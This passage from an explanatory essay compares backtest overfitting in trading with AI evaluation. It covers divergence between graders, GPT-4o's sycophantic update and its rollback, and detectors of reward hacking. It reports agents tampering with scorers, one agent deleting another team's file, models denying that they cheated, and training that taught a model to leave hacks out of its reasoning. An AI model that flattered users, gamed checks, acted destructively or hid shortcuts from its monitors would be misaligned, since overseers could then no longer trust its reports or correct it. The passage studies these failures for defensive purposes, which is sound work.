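A separate grader can share the training grader's flaws, however. In a medical run with a strong training grader, the panel's models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Training had made the answers longer and more complete, but also less accurate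 and less relevant. Adding more judges with the same rubric is like adding more tests of single features.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a monitor that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers after seeing the rubric, and the developer then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It takes little compute, but it depends on the rubric and so can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

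These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Set aside prompts that training will never use, and choose a second grader that differs from the first in its instructions as well as its underlying model. If the reward comes from a rubric, for example, the second grader could compare whole answers with the original model's.
2. Have both graders score answers to the same prompts at regular intervals.
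3. Fix a divergence rule before training starts. One possible rule is to stop when the second score, averaged over three gradings, is two standard errors below its earlier high and the training reward has risen since then.
4. Return to a checkpoint near the second score's peak.
5. Ask people, or a third grader, to score that checkpoint on new prompts, and report their result.

The last step is necessary because the peak is itself selected for being the highest score. In *Rubric Dropout*, each peak is the best of about 30 gradings. If 30 equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score would be about one point too high. That could account for part of the three-point decline on medical questions, but hardly any of the roughly 21-point decline on science questions.

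*Rubric Dropout* proposes preventing the decline by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. For the largest model, leaving out about half of the rubric raised the average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. But the peak score barely changed on medical questions (31.5% against 31.2%) and rose by only about 2 points on science questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the decline, and a developer with a good second grader could get much of that benefit by stopping training before the decline sets in.

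Each decision based on the second grader makes its scores less reliable as a check. Choosing one of 30 checkpoints uses at most log₂ 30, or 4.9, bits of feedback. With 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, Gallego's bound limits the overstatement in the chosen checkpoint's score to about 6% of the score's range, at 95% confidence. After 20 such runs, each planned using the results of the previous ones, the limit is about 19%. That limit is a worst case, and collecting new prompts resets it.

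The grader's flaws carry over to new prompts. If the grader overrates confident answers, developers who keep choosing the runs it prefers will end up with more confident models, and the grader will overrate those models on new prompts too. The bound doesn't cover this error. Developers should record every decision they base on the grader and reserve at least one kind of judgment, ideally from human experts, for the final check.

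### Benchmarks in order of time

Developers can also wait for new test questions, much as walk-forward validation tests a strategy on the period after its training data. LiveCodeBench adds contest problems in dated releases, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data end, whose solutions the model can't have memorized. Wang's test of GPT-5.6 Luna on past stock movements showed that such memorization remains a problem in recent models.

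To imitate walk-forward validation fully, evaluators would repeat the test with each new release and each new model. A lower score on recent problems might mean that a model had memorized the older ones, or just that the recent problems are harder. An older model whose training ended before either set appeared can help separate these explanations. If its score falls by the same amount, the recent problems are probably harder. But the samples are small enough that a modest effect of memorization could go unnoticed. On 150 problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points.

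Dated questions also stop being reliable held-out tests once models are trained on data collected after the questions were published. Gabor and colleagues used the same two LiveCodeBench releases for models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5, and the newest models' training data probably extend past the problems' publication dates.

Ordering questions by date doesn't improve how a program grades the answers, so a new problem with incomplete tests is as easy to exploit as an old one. EvilGenie's problems came from releases labeled by date, yet nine of them had faulty tests, and three heuristic solutions passed every test.

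### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest equivalent to live trading is releasing a model to real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

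The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

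The A/B test had much the same flaw as the new reward. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to score well.

Realized profit is what the trader wants, so a long enough trading record would show whether a strategy works. User approval would remain a proxy even with unlimited data, because someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that endorses a bad decision and discover the harm months later, or never connect it with the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking users again after a month would catch some of the harm, but not harm they don't notice.

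The full release did reveal the problem quickly. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model's behavior didn't meet its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. A live trial can expose a large, visible change in behavior within days, even when its main measure is flawed, if someone also examines what the model is doing. By the time OpenAI acted, however, the update had reached ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week.

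OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behavior, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in early test phase for users to give direct feedback. The testers' doubts were useful because they didn't depend on user ratings, but this one case can't show how reliable such doubts are, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

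## Examining how a score was earned

A strategy or model can score well on new data, with a second grader and in a live trial because of a flaw that all three tests share. The remaining check is to examine how it earned the score. Traders mostly have to do this indirectly, by asking why a strategy should make money, while AI developers can often read the model's work.

### A reason stated before the backtest

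In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019) ask whether a strategy has a sound economic basis and whether the researcher had that basis in mind before starting. To show why this matters, they searched for trading rules based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols and found one with an attractive backtest that nobody could have justified in advance. The rule bought stocks with one letter in third place and sold short stocks with another.

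Recording the reason for a trading rule before testing it matters because people can explain almost any result afterwards, and a language model can write the explanation in seconds. It also limits the search, since the researcher tests only the rules that follow from that reason.

A good explanation for why a trading rule works predicts something besides the profit. Suppose a fund buys on certain days of the month because it expects large institutions to invest new money then. If the fund is right, trading volume should rise on those days, and the effect should be weaker in stocks that the institutions don't hold. A rule fitted to noise would pass these extra tests only by chance.

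But a sensible reason does not protect against errors in the simulation. Wang's rule of buying stocks after good earnings news had one, yet its backtested profit came entirely from look-ahead.

### Did theory help?

If economic reasoning identifies real strategies, predictors with a theory behind them should hold up better than predictors that a computer found by brute force. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Theory Help Predict the Cross-Section of Stock Returns?* (2022). They sorted about 200 published predictors by the explanation given in the original papers. The papers attributed 18% to risk, meaning that investors earn the return for bearing a danger others want to avoid, and 59% to mispricing. The other 23% had no clear explanation.

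The researchers then compared the published predictors with those of their 29,000 mined accounting ratios that had similar returns and t-statistics over the original sample periods. After those periods, returns in both groups fell at similar rates, to about half their original level. Published predictors based on risk did no better than their mined counterparts. Returns on these risk-based predictors fell by 65% after publication, compared with 50% for the other published predictors.

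The 65% is especially hard to reconcile with the theories, because a payment for bearing risk should last as long as people dislike the risk, whereas competition should remove a mispricing once traders know about it. But only about 36 predictors were in the risk group, so the gap between 65% and 50% could be partly luck.

This is good evidence against treating a published explanation as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against the rule Arnott and colleagues propose, because a finished paper doesn't show whether the theory came before the result. Many of the theories may have been written to fit returns already found. The mined ratios had also passed a statistical test on decades of data, so the comparison shows that theory adds little once such evidence exists. When the record is short, a reason stated in advance may count for more.

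### Causal models

In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), López de Prado asks researchers to state which variables cause which and to choose their statistical controls accordingly, a stricter requirement than offering a story. He separates two kinds of false finding. In the first, a researcher mistakes noise for a pattern, usually after many trials. In the second, the pattern is real, but the researcher misspecifies the model by mistaking an association for a cause.

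A simple example shows how the second kind survives every test on new data. Suppose a company characteristic X has no effect on a stock's return Y, and a third variable Z, such as analysts' ratings at the end of the year, rises with both:

Z = X + Y + noise

If X, Y and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a regression of Y on X and Z gives

Y ≈ 0.5 Z − 0.5 X

This equation explains half of the variation in returns, and it will do so again on held-out data. But an investor who sells short the stocks with a high X will earn nothing, even though the equation seems to show that a high X lowers returns. The mistake was to control for Z, which is affected by the return. A causal diagram would have shown that Z should be left out, but deflating the result for the number of trials would not have caught the mistake.

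The diagram is itself a theory, and researchers can rarely run experiments on markets, so a wrong diagram may go unnoticed for years and lead to the wrong controls. The method is most dependable for ruling out the plainly impossible, such as a cause that comes after its effect.

### Language models as detectors

An AI agent leaves much better evidence of how it earned its score than a trading strategy does. Its transcript records the commands it ran, the files it changed, and often its written reasoning. Reading the transcript can reveal what the score doesn't show. Wang and colleagues point out that a grader that checks only the final answer can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

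In EvilGenie, language models that read the agents' code caught nearly all the clear cases of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on a wider range of behavior. It combined eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries in total, in a common format. The main tests used 5,021 items from six of these datasets, each a task with one model's response. Some responses were honest. In others, the model padded an answer to please a grader, passed a check without doing the task, interfered with the grading or hid how it had obtained its result.

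Six inexpensive language models, none specially trained for the task, read each item and estimated the probability that it was reward hacking. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher estimated probability than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
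|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, also had an AUROC of 0.960, but its provider withdrew it before it could finish one of the datasets.

These averages include weaker results on two datasets, MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four best detectors with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the rest, and the share of hacked runs they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The length and tool use may explain the gap, but the datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labeled them. Stronger models might do better, since none of the six was at the frontier.

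Detectors didn't always benefit from seeing the written reasoning in the transcripts. Removing it raised the AUROC of a small detector, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of items. Given the reasoning alone, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored only 0.645. Most of the useful evidence was therefore in the actions and answers recorded in the transcripts.

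### Detectors on datasets they have not seen

Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B as a detector. When they trained it on examples from all six datasets, its AUROC on new examples was 0.997. When they instead trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each dataset in turn, its AUROC averaged 0.895, compared with 0.859 before training.

The difference between 0.997 and 0.895 reflects the same problem that random held-out tests had with coding agents. New examples from a familiar dataset share its prompts, formats and labeling habits, so a detector can learn those instead of the behavior.

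The gain on unseen datasets was also uneven. AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose flawed metric is openly stated. The detector also assigned higher confidence to its mistakes. When the researchers trained it on free-form responses and tested it on multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.445, slightly worse than guessing. A detector trained on past exploits will probably perform closer to these results than to 0.997 on new ones.

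The study didn't include models trying to evade the detector. Its labels came from the original datasets, some of which relied on language models, so some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the labels.

### How often current agents cheat

A detector's usefulness depends on how common cheating is. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It lists cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large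 file that another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. The figures for Google's two models differ widely, so readers can infer little about a particular model from its developer.

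This design gives each model at least 125 runs. At that minimum, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% would be about four runs, which could be partly luck, but the gap between 8% and 50% is too large to be luck. The rates apply only to these scenarios, and a company's own tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

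### What a flag means when cheating is rare

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 10,000 agent runs. If a share π of the runs are hacked, and the detector flags a share t of the hacked runs and a share f of the honest ones, then

share of flagged runs that are hacked = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This is the same calculation as for the share of passing strategies that are real. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, f is 2.2%, and its accuracy of 93.4% implies that t is about 89% if half of the test items were hacked. By the same reasoning, t would be about 67% on the long agent transcripts if f stayed the same. For GPT-5 Nano, t is about 86% and f is 35.3%.

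| Detector | Runs hacked | Hacked runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% (100) | 89 | 218 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20% (2,000) | 1,780 | 176 | 91% |
| The same, long agent transcripts | 1% (100) | 67 | 218 | 24% |
| The same, long agent transcripts | 20% (2,000) | 1,340 | 176 | 88% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1% (100) | 86 | 3,495 | 2% |
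| GPT-5 Nano | 20% (2,000) | 1,720 | 2,824 | 38% |

A detector with 93% accuracy is therefore wrong about most of the runs it flags when only 1% are hacked. It can still save a lot of work. Someone who reads the 307 flagged runs in the first row will find 89 of the 100 hacked ones, while 307 runs picked at random would contain about three hacked ones. But a developer who automatically penalized every flagged run would penalize more than twice as many honest runs as hacked ones.

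When cheating is rare, the number of flags is also a poor measure of how common it is. The same 307 flags would appear if no run were hacked and the detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of honest runs instead of 2.2%. Gray Swan's grading must have had a lower false alarm rate than that, since it counted only 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs as cheating. Anyone measuring such a low rate needs to check by hand how often the detector flags runs known to be honest.

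A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two detectors' errors were independent, requiring both to flag a run would raise the share of correct flags in the first row from 29% to about 94%. Two language models reading the same transcript will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

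A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to leave things out. Google accidentally created such an incentive when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's reasoning during training, which it disclosed with the release of Gemini 4 Argon.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

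If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted suspicious words would instead have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the difference, although this compares only two runs. The training had affected the check as well as the behavior, much as mediocre trials could lower Gençay's threshold without improving any strategy.

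The risk probably varies between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what appears in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. A model with that much control could more easily leave a shortcut out of its reasoning.

### Gradient fingerprints

When the reasoning looks innocent, a developer can examine the model's internal computations. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, do this with gradients, the quantities that training uses to decide how to adjust a model. The gradient for an answer gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. The researchers' hypothesis is that honest answers and shortcuts push the parameters in different directions, even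 when the texts look alike. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a set of prompts and the model's answers, including its reasoning.
2. Find the five layers of the network where the internal representation changes most from one layer to the next.
3. Attach a small set of extra parameters to those layers and calculate each answer's gradient for these parameters only. The model itself doesn't change.
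4. Compress the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, and scale the result to length 1. This is the answer's fingerprint.
5. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters by similarity.
6. Read the 16 answers nearest the center of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the shortcuts. In the experiments, strong language models did this reading in place of a human expert.
7. Score every other answer by how close it is to each center.

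The researchers tested the method on small models, using math tasks, programming tasks and multiple-choice logic questions. In the math and programming tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. On the logic questions, a model could reason badly and still be rewarded for a lucky guess.

To find out which answers depended on the hint, they replaced it with a wrong one. If a model had copied the hint instead of solving the problem, its answer would now be wrong. Wang's leak test for trading agents, which randomized future data, used the same idea.

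Detection was measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most of the shortcuts and raises few false alarms. Fingerprints scored around 80% on the programming and logic tasks. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic. A third method, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the answer, scored about 60% on both. On math, fingerprints detected shortcuts from the earliest checkpoints, before they were obvious in the text. Fingerprints became less accurate once over 90% of answers were shortcuts, because the clustering tends to form two groups of similar size.

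The comparison puts reading the reasoning at some disadvantage, because the reader was Qwen2.5, an older model with at most 72 billion parameters. On the logic questions, the correct labels came from GPT-5, which read the reasoning with the solution at hand, so a better reader with more information can evidently do well there.

The researchers also used the fingerprints to choose training data. They stopped training before the model came to rely mostly on shortcuts, then sampled new answers from it. They kept the answers with correct final results, except those that likely used shortcuts, and trained the model further on them. The table shows accuracy without help from the loophole.

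| Further training | Math | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no safeguard | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Answers filtered by cutting reasoning short | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Answers filtered by fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

Fingerprints did best in all three settings, though on logic they beat the next method by only about seven questions out of 230. Models trained by reinforcement learning without any hints reached 48.4% on math and 36.5% on programming. For a developer who knew where the loophole was, removing it was therefore much better than filtering out its effects.

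Filtering can also favor shortcuts that the detector misses. In the math data that passed the fingerprint filter, 12% of the answers failed the test with the wrong hint, and further training reinforced those along with the honest ones. One round did little harm here, but over many rounds such shortcuts might make up a growing share of the remaining answers, so a developer would need to keep checking with a test that isn't used for filtering.

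Calculating a fingerprint requires the model's parameters, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do it without the developer's help. The auditor can still replace a suspected hint and see whether the answer changes, but has to know which hint to suspect.
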